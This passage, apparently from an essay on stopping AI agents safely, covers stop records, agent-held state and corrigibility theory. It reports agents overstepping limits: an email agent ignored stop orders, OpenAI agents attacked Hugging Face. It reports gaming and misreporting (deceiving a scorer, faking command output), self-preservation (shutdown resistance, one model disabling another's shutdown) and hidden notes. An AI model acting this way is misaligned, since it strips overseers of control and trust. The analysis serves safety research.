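Fencing tokens protect only the services that check them, and a bank is unlikely to check tokens issued by a customer. The company could send all payments through its own program, which would check the tokens and be the only program with the credentials for the bank account. A payment that A had already sent through this program could still reach the bank late, so each payment also needs an idempotency key.

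An operator can also use fencing to enforce a stop. The operator raises the number and registers it with the services but doesn't give it to any agent, so every remaining copy of the old agent has a number that is too low. Like revoking credentials, this works even if nobody knows where the copies are, but it doesn't stop them from running.

### When the store is down

If Symphony can't reach the issue tracker, it starts no new agents but lets the existing ones continue. This is reasonable for most coding tasks, since a tracker outage isn't evidence that the agents are doing bad work. But nobody can stop an agent through the tracker until the tracker is back. An operator would have to shut down the orchestrator and kill the agents directly, then change the tasks' status before restarting the orchestrator. Otherwise it would find the tasks still active and start new agents for them.

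Metere's runtime does the opposite and pauses a process whose lease has lapsed. A compromise is to let an agent continue on its last confirmed order for a limited time. With a five-minute limit, an invoice agent that makes a €4,000 payment every ten seconds could send 30 payments, worth €120,000. With a one-minute limit, it could send six, worth €24,000, but brief outages would interrupt it more often. An agent that only reads documents could safely have a limit of several hours.

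*Thoughts on Welcome to Gas Town*, an outside analysis, suggests that Gas Town's database is a single point of failure, since both the agents that do the work and those that monitor them seem to need it. But Gas Town keeps parking orders in a local folder, so they may still be readable if there is a problem with the database. Operators of other systems could also keep a second, very simple stop order outside the main store, as long as the loop follows whichever of the two is stricter.

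### Who may write to the record

An external record gives people little control over an agent that can edit it. Symphony's orchestrator mainly reads the tracker, and the coding agents usually make the changes, such as updating the status of their tasks. An optional tool lets an agent send the tracker any request using Symphony's access key. The tool hides the key so the agent can't copy it, but the agent can still do anything the key allows.

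An agent that can change a task's status in the tracker could cancel a stop order by accident. Suppose the orchestrator checks the tracker at 10:05:00, and an engineer moves a task to Human Review at 10:05:10 to stop the agent. At 10:05:20 the agent finishes a step and, as its instructions require, sets the task to In Progress. When the orchestrator checks again at 10:05:30, it finds an active task and leaves the agent running, because the agent overwrote the engineer's order before the orchestrator could read it.

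Agents can also create new tasks. At OpenAI, agents that notice a possible improvement file it as a task for people to evaluate, and other agents pick up many of these tasks. Symphony's creator once tested the system's capacity by telling an agent to keep filing feature requests for a small to-do application. Symphony assigned agents to the requests, and the agents constantly broke each other's work. That agent was following instructions, but an agent whose task is about to end could file the remaining work as a new task without being asked. If new tasks start with the status Todo, another agent will continue the work that somebody has just cancelled.

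Symphony is also governed by a file that lists which statuses are active and which are terminal. The file normally sits in the repository that the agents edit, and Symphony applies changes to it without a restart. If an agent's edit reached the copy that Symphony reads, "Cancelled" could become an active status, so a person should review every change to this file.

Gas Town's permissions are looser still. All its agents write directly to the main version of the database, and programs on the same machine connect to it as the administrator without a password, so any agent could remove a docking label. Gas Town also compresses the database's history into a single entry every day, which would erase the versions that showed the removal. A separate table lists who changed what, but an agent with administrator rights could edit that too.

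A safer design would divide the records according to who may write them.

| Record | Who should write it |
|---|---|
| Progress, results and comments on the agent's own task | The agent |
| A request to pause or end its own task | The agent |
| Proposals for new tasks | The agent, with a status that starts nothing |
| Whether an agent is running | The supervisor, from observation |
| Claims, fencing tokens and the history of changes | The store itself |
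| Orders to start or resume a task | People |
| The goal of a task and approvals for its actions | People |
| Restart limits, the meaning of each status and the permissions themselves | People |

An agent can safely have the right to stop its own task, but only people should be able to start the task again. Similarly, a supervisor should be able to restart an agent within limits that people have set, but not to extend those limits. Bernstein's *agent crash loop*, a guide to another program for running coding agents, describes a supervisor that parks a session after too many crashes and doesn't restart it until somebody resumes it.

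Kubernetes supports a similar division by storing the state users want separately from the state controllers report, and an administrator can grant permission to change one without the other. A company that uses Symphony could replace the general tracker tool with two narrow ones, one that lets an agent comment on its current task and another that lets it move the task to Human Review. The second tool should work only while the task is active. Otherwise, a late request could move a cancelled task to Human Review.

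The agents should also have their own account on the tracker. If Symphony uses an engineer's personal key, the tracker can't distinguish the agents' changes from the engineer's, so it can't restrict the agents separately or show who reopened a task. Even a separate account with narrow tools is not enough if the agents can reach the tracker another way, such as through a browser where an engineer is logged in.

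## State that the agent keeps for itself

After an operator closes a task in the tracker and kills the agent, something the agent wrote or set up may remain. Suppose the invoice agent notices that a supplier called Norda often changes its bank account. It saves a note that says, "Norda: new account numbers are normal, no need to check." The note is not an order, so nobody has restricted who may write it, and nobody reads it before restarting the agent. Months later, a thief sends a false invoice in Norda's name, and a new agent reads the note and pays the invoice.

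The note is an example of agent-held state: information or resources that the agent holds or controls outside the operator's records, and that affect its later behaviour. Such state can do harm in three ways. If a stop destroys it, stopping becomes more disruptive. If it survives, it can carry a fault or an unapproved aim into the next run. If nobody can read it, the operator can't judge whether resuming is safe.

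### Where agent-held state lives

| State | Does a kill erase it? | Can the operator read it? | Does a restart bring it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Yes, unless the harness has saved the text | Yes, if the harness logs it | Only if the harness reloads it |
| Summaries of earlier context | Yes, unless the harness has saved them | Yes, but the text they replaced may be gone | Only if the harness reloads them |
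| Memory files | No, unless they sit in a sandbox that ends too | Usually, since most are plain text | Yes, if the new agent reads them |
| Messages to other agents | No | Only if the operator knows where they are | A new agent may find them, and other agents can act on them without any restart |
| Scheduled jobs | No | Yes, if they are in a scheduler the operator knows about | The job may itself start the agent |
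| Credentials | No; they work until they expire or somebody revokes them | The issuer has a list, but not of who holds a copy | Yes, if a saved copy remains |
| Copies of the agent | No | Only if the operator can find them | They need no restart, because they are still running |
| Trained weights | No | The numbers, but mostly not what they mean | Yes, every time |

An agent normally can't change its weights, the numbers that make up the model, though it can change the other state in the table. The table includes the weights because training can leave a tendency in them that restarting doesn't remove.

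State can also move from one row to another. An agent can copy a sentence from its context into a memory file in a fraction of a second, so an operator can't assume that killing the agent erases what was in its context. Credentials can also be used to create copies of the agent. Anthropic warns that an attacker who obtains an agent's access tokens can start new, unrestricted sessions and give them work.

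### What a stop destroys

If nobody has saved an agent's context, killing the agent can lose hours of work, so an operator who only mildly suspects a problem may let it continue. An agent's work can also change as such a loss approaches, even if nobody stops the agent. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and Anthropic's engineers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it neared this limit. They changed the harness to give the model a fresh context from time to time. The next model they tried, Claude Opus 4.5, did not have the problem, so the resets were no longer needed. Corrigibility researchers also study the possibility that an agent pursuing a goal might try to protect its state.

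### What a summary leaves out

When a long task fills the context, many harnesses use compaction. The model summarises the older text, the harness replaces that text with the summary, and the agent continues from there. Anthropic describes this as an irreversible decision, because the harness can recover the removed text only if it has saved a copy, and it is hard to know what later steps will need.

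Suppose a user writes, "Suggest emails to delete, but delete nothing until I agree." This instruction takes about 15 tokens, the short pieces of text that models read. The harness compacts the context when it reaches 180,000 tokens, so the instruction is about one part in 12,000 of what the model must summarise, and the rest is emails and the agent's comments on them. The summary might read, "The user wants to clear out old emails. I have reviewed 600, and 410 are suitable for deletion." Both sentences are true, but the agent now has a list of emails to delete and no instruction to wait for the user's agreement.

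Restrictions are especially easy to lose when a conversation is compacted into a summary. An agent that obeys an instruction not to delete files, for example, leaves little evidence of the instruction in the conversation, because there is no deletion and no event that shows why. A long task may also need many compactions, each summarising the previous summary. If an instruction has a 95% chance of surviving each one, independently of the others, its chance of surviving twenty is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

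The harness can avoid this by copying the user's instructions word for word into the context after each compaction. A safer method is to enforce the restriction in ordinary code. The agent could have permission to read and label emails but not to delete them, and a separate program could delete the ones the user had ticked. Storing the full conversation outside the context also helps, since the harness can then reread the original instruction before a risky action, but only if a developer has specified when it should do so.

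### The deleted inbox

Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described what she believed was a loss of this kind on 23 February 2026. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a Mac mini. As Willison quotes her, she had told it to suggest what to archive or delete in her inbox, but "don't action until I tell you to". Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the procedure had worked for weeks in a test inbox. Yue said her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost the instruction, and the agent began deleting emails.

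Yue noticed and asked the agent what it was doing. Within three minutes she was writing "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent continued, with a comment in its commands about looping until everything old was gone. She ran to the computer, where she reportedly had to end the program, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026). Accounts of the damage differ. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports that more than 200 emails were deleted, Goldman's report describes the agents deleting the entire inbox, and the incident database refers only to an attempt.

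The cause is uncertain too. CoClaw, an unofficial site about OpenClaw, points out that the public material doesn't independently confirm that compaction lost the instruction. Another possible cause is an older instruction left in the agent's files. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that when somebody asked Yue whether other instructions had told the agent to be proactive, she replied that she had already deleted all the ones she could find but might have missed something. If she had, the agent would have been following what she missed, and compaction may also have lost the later instruction.

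Under both explanations, only a sentence in the agent's context kept it from deleting emails. Weeks of testing didn't reveal this weakness because, by Yue's account, the small inbox never triggered compaction. To find out whether an instruction survives compaction, a developer has to run the test well past the context limit, preferably through several compactions.

### Notes for the next agent

After the deletions, the OpenClaw agent acknowledged that it had violated Yue's instructions and wrote a new rule in its memory, which TechBriefly reports as a ban on bulk email operations without explicit approval. Restarting the agent with an empty memory would have erased this rule.

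The rule was sensible, but the agent could as easily have saved a wrong one. A saved rule also works only while it is in the context, and another compaction could remove it. Agents can usefully propose such rules, but a person should approve them before they take effect, and the harness should enforce the important ones.

An agent could also use notes to pass on an aim that its developers reject. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) includes tests by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. In some of these tests, an early version of the model tried to undermine its developers' intentions by leaving hidden notes for future instances of itself. Apollo thought the attempts would probably not have worked in practice, and Anthropic released a later version of the model.

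A future instance has the same weights as the one that wrote the note but none of its context. If an operator had killed the first instance and started another, the restart would have erased the first one's reasoning but left the note for the second to find. Handover notes are a normal part of long tasks, and a harmful note works the same way as a useful one. The operator has to know that the note exists, be able to read it, and decide whether the next instance should receive it.

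### The message board at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI built up a shared memory that nobody had approved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws and intended each agent to work alone. The agents found that they could leave text for one another in the service they installed software from. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents left more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board.

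Many of the agents had impossible tasks, and they used the board to look for ways to deceive the program they thought would score them. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly hoping to learn how the scoring worked. Agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part.

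The board outlasted almost everything around it.

| Event | What disappeared | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| An agent's container reset | The agent's memory of its recent work | Its posts, which sometimes included backups of its notes |
| An agent finished its task | The agent | Its posts and, in some cases, a script that sent one more message to the board |
| Many agents stopped at once on 12 July | All eleven of the main coordinators that METR's analysis identified | The board, which a later group of agents found and used |

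The agent that founded the board passed its work to a successor with the same task and a much larger budget. About ten hours after the first message, the successor asked for the founder's notes. The founder posted a file of findings and unfinished projects, and the successor skipped one investigation because the notes listed it as done. It then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, 9 had received work that originated with the successor.

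In the handover, the founder mistakenly told its successor that the scorer would check how an agent had obtained its answer. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI ran no such check, yet the agents using the board spent much of their effort over the following days trying to defeat it. Each new agent that read the board could pick up the same false belief, just as an agent restored from an old context keeps its early errors.

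OpenAI had tried something close to a clean restart before this board existed. Agents had been exchanging messages through the same service in late June, and their activity caused an outage on 4 July. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the service with a fresh copy, which erased the messages. New tests began on 7 July, and by the following afternoon agents were leaving messages again. That evening, one of them started the main board without knowing about any other board. In its first three hours, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages.

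The new agents couldn't read the erased messages, so the behaviour must have had another source. The wipe hadn't changed the models or the kind of task, and the agents still had a shared place to write. Researchers told METR that these models had tended to improvise message boards since at least May, and OpenAI has said that agents used such boards during training, so the tendency may be in the weights. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack and barred its researchers from using it.

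Activity on the board fell sharply after many agents stopped on 12 July. An outside process probably killed them, though METR doesn't know why. Later agents still adopted a method of signing messages that the first group had developed.

### Records that nobody can read

Before resuming tests like these, an operator would want to know what the agents had left behind. METR's investigation shows how hard it can be to find out, even with the developer's help. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of model calls. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, many of them millions of tokens long. They identified 5,855 files on the board, decoded 4,489 and ran or inspected far fewer.

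The messages were mostly strings of capital letters, abbreviations and task numbers. Other agents often seemed to understand them immediately, even when they contained too little context for a human reader. METR suggests that the agents shared the missing context because they were instances of the same or similar models doing similar work. An operator might have a complete copy of an agent's notes and still not know how the next agent would interpret them.

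The transcripts were not fully reliable either. In at least 96 of them, an agent had made a command appear to return a false result. All the cases METR found were small experiments, but more skilful falsification would have been harder to notice.

METR had to leave most of the reading to other AI agents, which made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were investigating. These readers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, and METR couldn't rule out that the readers had misled it. An operator also can't rely on agents to report a hidden store. A search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a human, but none of them did.

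Some stores are also outside the operator's control. *How good are slop-vestigators* describes a benchmark that tests how well models investigate such incidents. It uses the logs of another message board that OpenAI agents made on an obscure German wiki. OpenAI could replace its own software service, but it would have needed the wiki's owners to remove those messages.

An operator who can't read the saved state can restart without it. The new agent would get an empty memory, new credentials and only facts that people had checked. This keeps out any hidden notes in the old state, but it also throws away useful work, so stopping the agent once again sets back its task.

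### Tasks without memory

Another approach is to build systems that accumulate very little state. Eric Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, proposed restarting a system from the same saved state before every task so that it would not keep what it had learned. Engineers normally restore a checkpoint for the opposite reason, to keep an agent's progress. He added that starting every task from the same state makes behaviour more consistent and debugging easier.

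Drexler had in mind AI systems that improve themselves rapidly, whose inner workings nobody understands, and that commercial pressure brings into use before anyone knows how to control them. But the method also suits today's agents. For the invoice agent, the harness could start a new process for each invoice and give it the invoice, the supplier's record and the manager's approval. The process would answer "pay", "hold" or "ask a person", and the harness would then delete everything else. Killing the process would lose the work on one invoice at most. The note about Norda could not exist, because the process would have nowhere to write it.

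This makes an agent's work resemble the short, separate requests that Candea and Fox designed crash-only software to handle. They wanted components quick to restart, while Drexler wanted to limit what a powerful system could learn about the world.

Drexler also described a looser version, in which a system may keep the products of its work in a compact, standard form, such as a theorem or a circuit design. In his example, some components of an engineering system generate designs and others test them. A curator stores the best designs in a catalogue for later use. The system gets better at engineering over time, but it keeps no free-form record of what it has done.

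In a later essay, Drexler extended the idea to projects such as building a factory or developing a drug. Some AI models would propose plans, others would criticise them, and separate agents would carry out the chosen plan in small steps, each with a time limit and a budget. The goal would be given as an instruction each time, and the plan would be a document that people could read. He considered a poorly explained plan a good candidate for rejection. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* restates his view that structured workflows can direct very capable AI without autonomous agents with their own agendas.

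Restarting an agent doesn't clear its weights, and Drexler had a separate proposal for them. Developers would first produce the most compact system that could still learn, on the theory that detailed plans about the outside world take up space, so compression would remove them. They would then teach the system only the specialised knowledge it needed. Developers do almost the reverse with today's language models, training them on enormous amounts of general text. An agent built on one would begin every task in the same state, but that state would include broad knowledge and any bad tendencies from training.

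### What short tasks lose

Some work is hard to divide. A person assessing a long book forms an overall impression that changes with each chapter, and chapter summaries don't contain all of it. A programmer who has spent a day looking for a bug knows many things that didn't seem worth writing down. If a new process takes over at every step, somebody has to decide each time what to pass on, which is the same problem as in compaction.

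One advantage of short tasks over compaction is that people can design the handover in advance. A form for the email task could have a required field for restrictions, and the harness could refuse to start a process if that field was empty. But the designers have to foresee what will matter. A form with no field for an observation like "this supplier's invoices look odd lately" would lose it at every handover.

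The evidence on how much competence an agent loses is mixed. Experiments on retries suggest that a clean start can clear away earlier mistakes but also discards useful lessons. METR thought that the agents on the message board had reached some results that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. None of this directly measures how much competence an agent would lose under Drexler's design, but it suggests that shared memory is valuable enough that companies would be reluctant to give it up.

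### Many short processes, one long project

A further objection is that a series of short processes can behave like one persistent agent if each leaves something for the next. Drexler recognised this problem, warning that safe components could combine into a risky system and that his techniques could not ensure safety by themselves. He also noted that no sharp line separates the reasoning needed to design a circuit from that needed for strategic planning.

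How much the processes can pass on depends on the form of their answers. A choice between "pay", "hold" and "ask a person" carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. A thousand invoices could carry about 1,600 bits, enough for roughly two sentences of ordinary text, and only if later processes could see the earlier answers. Adding a 500-character comment field would let the same invoices carry up to 500,000 characters, the length of a novel, which could undo most of the benefit of erasing the memory.

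The OpenAI incident shows that separate processes can sustain a common project without each one trying to survive. Each agent had its own task, its own container and a limited budget, but the work continued as individual agents came and went. The budget limits even helped the project, because coordinators could give experiments that might end an agent's run to agents with little budget left, which had less to lose. Some agreed in order to help the others, although they would never learn the result.

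Drexler proposes to reduce the danger of AI systems cooperating by making them different from one another. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* argues that collusion becomes harder as the participants grow more numerous, have more varied knowledge and roles, and include opponents such as auditors and competitors. The agents at OpenAI were numerous but met few of the other conditions. Nearly all ran on one model, they had similar tasks, and they shared an interest in deceiving the scorer. The incident shows that large numbers offer little protection when the agents are so alike, but it doesn't refute Drexler's argument.

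It also tested isolation that had failed rather than the narrow, fixed channels that Drexler proposed. A company that adopted his design would have to find every place where one process can write and a later one can read, including software caches and public websites. To stop a project that had already spread through such places, the company would have to clear them as well as kill the processes. It would also have to change the model, task or access that allowed the project to start, or the next batch of agents might start it again.

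## Crash-restart design compared with corrigibility

The agents on OpenAI's message board kept a shared project going without individually trying to survive. AI safety researchers have worried for longer about a single agent that tries to keep itself running. A supervisor that can kill a program from outside offers some protection against such an agent, but it doesn't remove the agent's motive to resist. Corrigibility research examines where that motive comes from and whether developers can remove it.

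### Why an agent might resist

Soares and colleagues assume that programmers are unlikely to specify a complicated goal correctly on the first try, so at some point they will want to stop the agent and change it. But the agent chooses the actions that best serve its current goal, and for almost any goal, it can achieve more if it keeps running. A capable agent may find ways to keep running, such as disabling the shutdown code, persuading the programmers not to use it, or building a helper that has no off switch.

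On this argument, an agent with the goal of paying every invoice would resist being stopped, even without a fear of death, because a stopped agent pays none. Even if it learned that its programmers had meant it to pay only genuine invoices, it would still resist correction, because it would judge the correction by its current goal and the correction would mean fewer payments.

Rewarding the agent for shutting down could help, but the right amount is hard to set. Suppose the agent expects 100 points from finishing its work. It would gain by preventing a shutdown that earns 20 points or by provoking one that earns 500, perhaps by alarming the programmers into pressing the button. Soares and colleagues prove both results for a simple model. A reward of exactly 100 would remove both incentives, but only until the agent's prospects changed as it worked. If it won a lottery and could now expect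 1,000 points, it would want to avoid shutdown again.

### Three theorems about a shutdown button

Those proofs cover agents that maximise expected utility, the probability-weighted average of a numerical score over all possible outcomes. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems for a wider class of agents. The agent in his model can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to get them to press it.

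According to the first theorem, an agent that prefers to stay on will reliably try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed, and one that prefers to shut down will reliably try to get it pressed. The theorem has six conditions, and an agent could hardly be useful without some of them. For example, it has to think at least one step ahead and prefer a better chance of an outcome it likes more. Three others keep its preferences consistent. The sixth is that the agent cares about tampering with the button only for its consequences.

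The second theorem suggests that useful agents will often have a preference about the button. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts. Its history, the full sequence of events up to its shutdown, can be short or long and can contain zero to five discoveries. Between histories of the same length, it prefers the one with more discoveries. Suppose its preferences are complete, meaning that it either prefers one of any two histories or is indifferent between them. Each short history can then tie with at most one long history, because changing the number of discoveries in either would break the tie. So at most 6 of the 36 pairs of a short and a long history can be ties. In the other 30 or more, the agent prefers one shutdown time to the other, and by the first theorem it will act on that preference.

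The third theorem shows that the more patient an agent is, the more progress on its task it will give up to tamper with the button. A useful agent must be patient enough to give up a small gain now for a larger one later. Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts in the next step than 50 in this one, and sees no value in an extra step without discoveries. It would then also give up the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering the 101.

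Thornley uses the theorems as a checklist, since an agent that reliably leaves the button alone must violate at least one of their conditions. Developers could try to make the agent violate the sixth condition by training it to dislike tampering. But they can train only against the kinds of tampering they think of, and the agent might still make a decoy button, enlist another agent or hide the behaviour that would lead people to press the real button. Thornley argues that nobody understands AI systems well enough to confirm that the aversion covers every kind of tampering, or that it would outweigh an unusually large gain from tampering.

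### A challenge to the argument

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, does not dispute most of these conditions but denies that the theorems show it would be hard to shut down an agent whose actions were leading to an existential catastrophe. He points out that an agent may have several goals, and that staying on may help with one but conflict with another, such as respecting people's wishes. A catastrophe would also defeat many of the goals an agent might have.

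Thorstad's main objection to Thornley is that nobody in the model asks the agent to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it but drops it when told to. A request can change an agent's choice because it is evidence that continuing would turn out badly, and because an agent that cares about people's wishes won't be indifferent between obeying a request and tampering with the shutdown button after receiving one. Thorstad accepts that an agent may not always do what people want, but he thinks that is very different from ignoring an emphatic warning of disaster.

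Thorstad also rejects a formal argument by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. They assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training, whatever that goal would imply in new situations. Thorstad replies that a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one.

These objections are strongest for the catastrophes Thorstad has in mind. An operator who stops the invoice agent for a software update isn't warning it of anything, so the request gives it little reason to think that paying invoices is wrong. The objections also depend on the agent caring about what people want, and an operator may be stopping it because it doesn't. But the theorems can't show how often real agents have the preferences they describe, and Thorstad is right to ask for more evidence on that.

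### How interruptions can bias learning

An agent could also learn to avoid interruptions. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), describe a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse or earn a larger reward by carrying in boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and a person then has to shut the robot down and bring it in. The robot may learn to stay inside, although nobody meant to discourage it from going out. (This is Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of *Corrigibility*, not the Armstrong who developed Erlang.)

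In a second, numerical example, one action earns 0.9 at every step and never leads to an interruption. Another earns 1 at every step but takes the agent to a place where the operator interrupts it at least half the time, and an interrupted step earns nothing. Each step's reward counts half as much as the previous step's. Without interruptions, the first action is worth 1.8 and the second 2. With interruptions, the second is worth less than 1.75, so an agent that takes interruptions into account chooses the first.

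Whether an agent learns this lesson depends on its learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard rules, both estimate the value of an action from its immediate reward and the estimated value of what comes next. They differ in which next action they use:

Q-learning: reward + γ × (value of the best next action)

Sarsa: reward + γ × (value of the next action actually taken)

The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the robot gets no reward for stepping outside, the best action outside is worth 10, a forced shutdown is worth 0, and γ is 0.9. If the operator interrupts half the trips, Q-learning still uses 10 every time and values stepping outside at 9. Sarsa uses 10 on half the trips and 0 on the rest, so its estimate averages 4.5. Orseau and Armstrong correct Sarsa by replacing the forced action in the formula with one drawn from the agent's own policy,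 the rule it uses to choose actions when it isn't interrupted.

The guarantee holds only in the long run. Some interruptions must fail at random early on so that the agent can explore enough, although the chance that the button works can rise towards certainty. An operator would not want an emergency stop that sometimes fails. Orseau and Armstrong also left open whether the result extends to policy search, a family of methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly and that developers commonly use to train language models.

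A safely interruptible agent learns to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again, so it has no reason to resist an interruption or prepare for one. If the operator shuts it down at two every night, it won't save its work beforehand. Orseau and Armstrong thought that scheduled interruptions might need a completely different solution. Checkpoints are part of a solution, because the harness can save the work whether or not the agent has prepared.

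### What an agent gains by avoiding a stop

Crash-restart design doesn't change an agent's goal, but it does change how much of that goal the agent loses when somebody stops it. A short calculation shows how much difference this makes. Let *V* be the value, by the agent's own standard, of continuing without a stop. If somebody stops the agent, it has a probability *p* of resuming the same task with the same goal. It then gets *V* minus *c*, the cost of the pause. If it doesn't resume, the outcome is worth only *V*′. A stop is therefore worth

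*p*(*V* − *c*) + (1 − *p*)*V*′

on average, and the gain from avoiding it is

*V* − [*p*(*V* − *c*) + (1 − *p*)*V*′] = (1 − *p*)(*V* − *V*′) + *pc*.

The table gives the gain for *V* = 100, *V*′ = 0 and *c* = 1.

| Chance of resuming with the same goal | Gain from avoiding the stop |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 50.5 |
| 0.9 | 10.9 |
| 0.99 | 1.99 |
| 1 | 1 |

If the effort and risk of resisting take 5 points from the agent's score, it gains by resisting whenever its chance of resuming is below about 96%. A dependable supervisor raises *p* and good checkpoints lower *c*, and together they can remove most of the motive to resist a pause. But unless the agent loses no points by pausing and is certain to resume, it would still have a small reason to resist if it could do so without losing points.

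Reliable resumption doesn't help when the operator terminates the agent or changes its goal, because *p* is 0 in both cases. If terminated, the agent would lose the full 100 points. After a change of goal, the program may restart perfectly, but it no longer pursues the old goal, and *V*′ is the value of the new agent's work by the old agent's standard. If the operator changes the invoice agent so that it holds back a fifth of the invoices for checking, *V*′ might be 80, and the agent would gain 20 points by avoiding the change. If the new goal were to recover past payments, *V*′ might be −50 and the gain 150. An agent therefore has more reason to resist large corrections than small ones, although the large ones may be the most urgent.

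The agent's incentive to resist a stop depends on its own estimate of *p*, so an operator can't safely disguise terminations as pauses. If an agent knows that one in ten announced pauses is permanent, it will put *p* at 0.9 for all of them, and its gain from avoiding even a genuine pause will rise to 10.9. An agent could also raise *p* itself, for example by scheduling its own restart. It would then have less reason to resist a stop, but only because the operator could no longer make the stop permanent.

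Short, bounded tasks reduce *V* instead. If an agent cares about only one invoice at a time, it loses very little by being terminated. This works only if the agent's goal ends with the task. A developer can write that limit into the instructions but can't easily verify it in the model.

### What models do in shutdown tests

The calculation assumes an agent that weighs outcomes by their probability and cares only about its goal. Experiments by Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, give some idea of whether language models act this way. Thorstad reports that when a shutdown would have interrupted a set of maths problems, the three most capable of 13 models resisted 88% to 95% of the time. These were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all from 2025.

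| What the prompt added | GPT-5 | o3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction to comply with shutdown | 0% | 2% | 72% |
| That this applied even if it interfered with the task | – | – | 67% |
| That it took priority over any other instruction | – | – | 2% |

If models followed the calculation, they would resist more when a stop was permanent. Futurism's *Go Out Swinging* reports that the sentence "You will never run again" seemed to increase resistance. Palisade's researchers suspect instead that such dramatic wording leads models to infer that the situation is fictional. Models also resisted when the prompt made clear that the shutdown would affect only their computer environment. This is consistent with the calculation, because the maths problems would still have gone unfinished, so a model that cared about the task would have lost just as much. A direct test would compare how much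 models resist when told that the task will resume and when told that it won't.

Other results don't fit the calculation well. Google DeepMind researchers told three models that the shutdown would wipe them and replace them with a more capable system, which should have put *p* at 0. According to Thorstad, resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the researchers told the models exactly how to comply. BlueDot Impact's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited* repeated a test on OpenAI's o4-mini with DeepMind's clearer instructions and found no resistance in 100 runs. In this setting, the models seem to have been confused about which instruction took priority, rather than weighing up their future. Some models in the *ShutdownMod* tests may have been confused in the same way.

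The evidence on whether a prompt has to provoke such behaviour is mixed. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports a DeepMind finding that scheming or sabotage for self-preservation fell to almost nothing when the prompt didn't stress the importance of the goal. The researchers noted that businesses almost never use such language in their prompts. But a team from Berkeley and Santa Cruz didn't use it either, and still found models protecting one another. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another model it had a good history with. A promise to restart Gemini would not have removed its motive to protect the other model, because Gemini was not the one facing shutdown.

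In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, partly because some of its models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. The commitment is relevant to *p* because it makes retirement reversible in principle, but Anthropic did not promise to run the models again. Stored weights also contain no record of a task in progress, so an agent that wanted to finish paying invoices would lose as much as before, though a model that cared about its own continued existence might find some reassurance.

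### Remedies that change the agent

Corrigibility researchers want to remove an agent's motive to resist termination and changes of goal as well as pauses. With utility indifference, when somebody presses the shutdown button, the agent's score rises by exactly what it expected to lose, so the agent never gains by avoiding the press. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent shuts down when told to and won't accept even a slightly lower score to make a press more or less likely.

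They also show how it fails, using the example of an agent that writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site. The agent won't accept even a slight inconvenience to make the machines obey a shutdown command, because the compensation covers whatever it loses if they don't. This is a serious flaw for an operator, since a kill most easily misses subagents and background jobs.

The compensation can also encourage the agent to arrange its own shutdown. Suppose it scores 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so it expects 5. It could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, when the agent scores 10. Since the compensation equals the agent's expected score when the button is not pressed, the agent would also receive 10 after tails. Building the arm raises its expected score from 5 to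 10, so it would build the arm even though doing so doesn't make heads more likely.

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes a later version of indifference that fixes the subagent problem but gives the agent no reason to keep people properly informed.

In the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, the agent wants what a person wants but is unsure what that is, so an order to stop gives it useful information. Suppose it thinks a payment has a 90% chance of being worth 10 to the company and a 10% chance of costing it 10. Paying at once is worth 8 on average. If the agent waits for a person who blocks only the bad payments, the average rises to 9, so it leaves the off switch enabled. But if the person makes the wrong decision one time in five, waiting is worth only 7, and the agent does better to pay without asking. Carey and Everitt note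 that such agents may also ignore instructions if they start from wrong assumptions about what people want.

Thornley himself proposes giving the agent incomplete preferences, so that it has preferences only between histories of the same length. It would still prefer five discoveries to four if both histories ended at the same time, but it would have no preference between a short history and a long one, however many discoveries each contained. It would then have no reason to give up discoveries to delay shutdown. Thorstad describes experiments by Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained simple agents in this way to collect coins in small grid worlds. The agents chose almost at random between game lengths and played nearly perfectly for whichever length they got.

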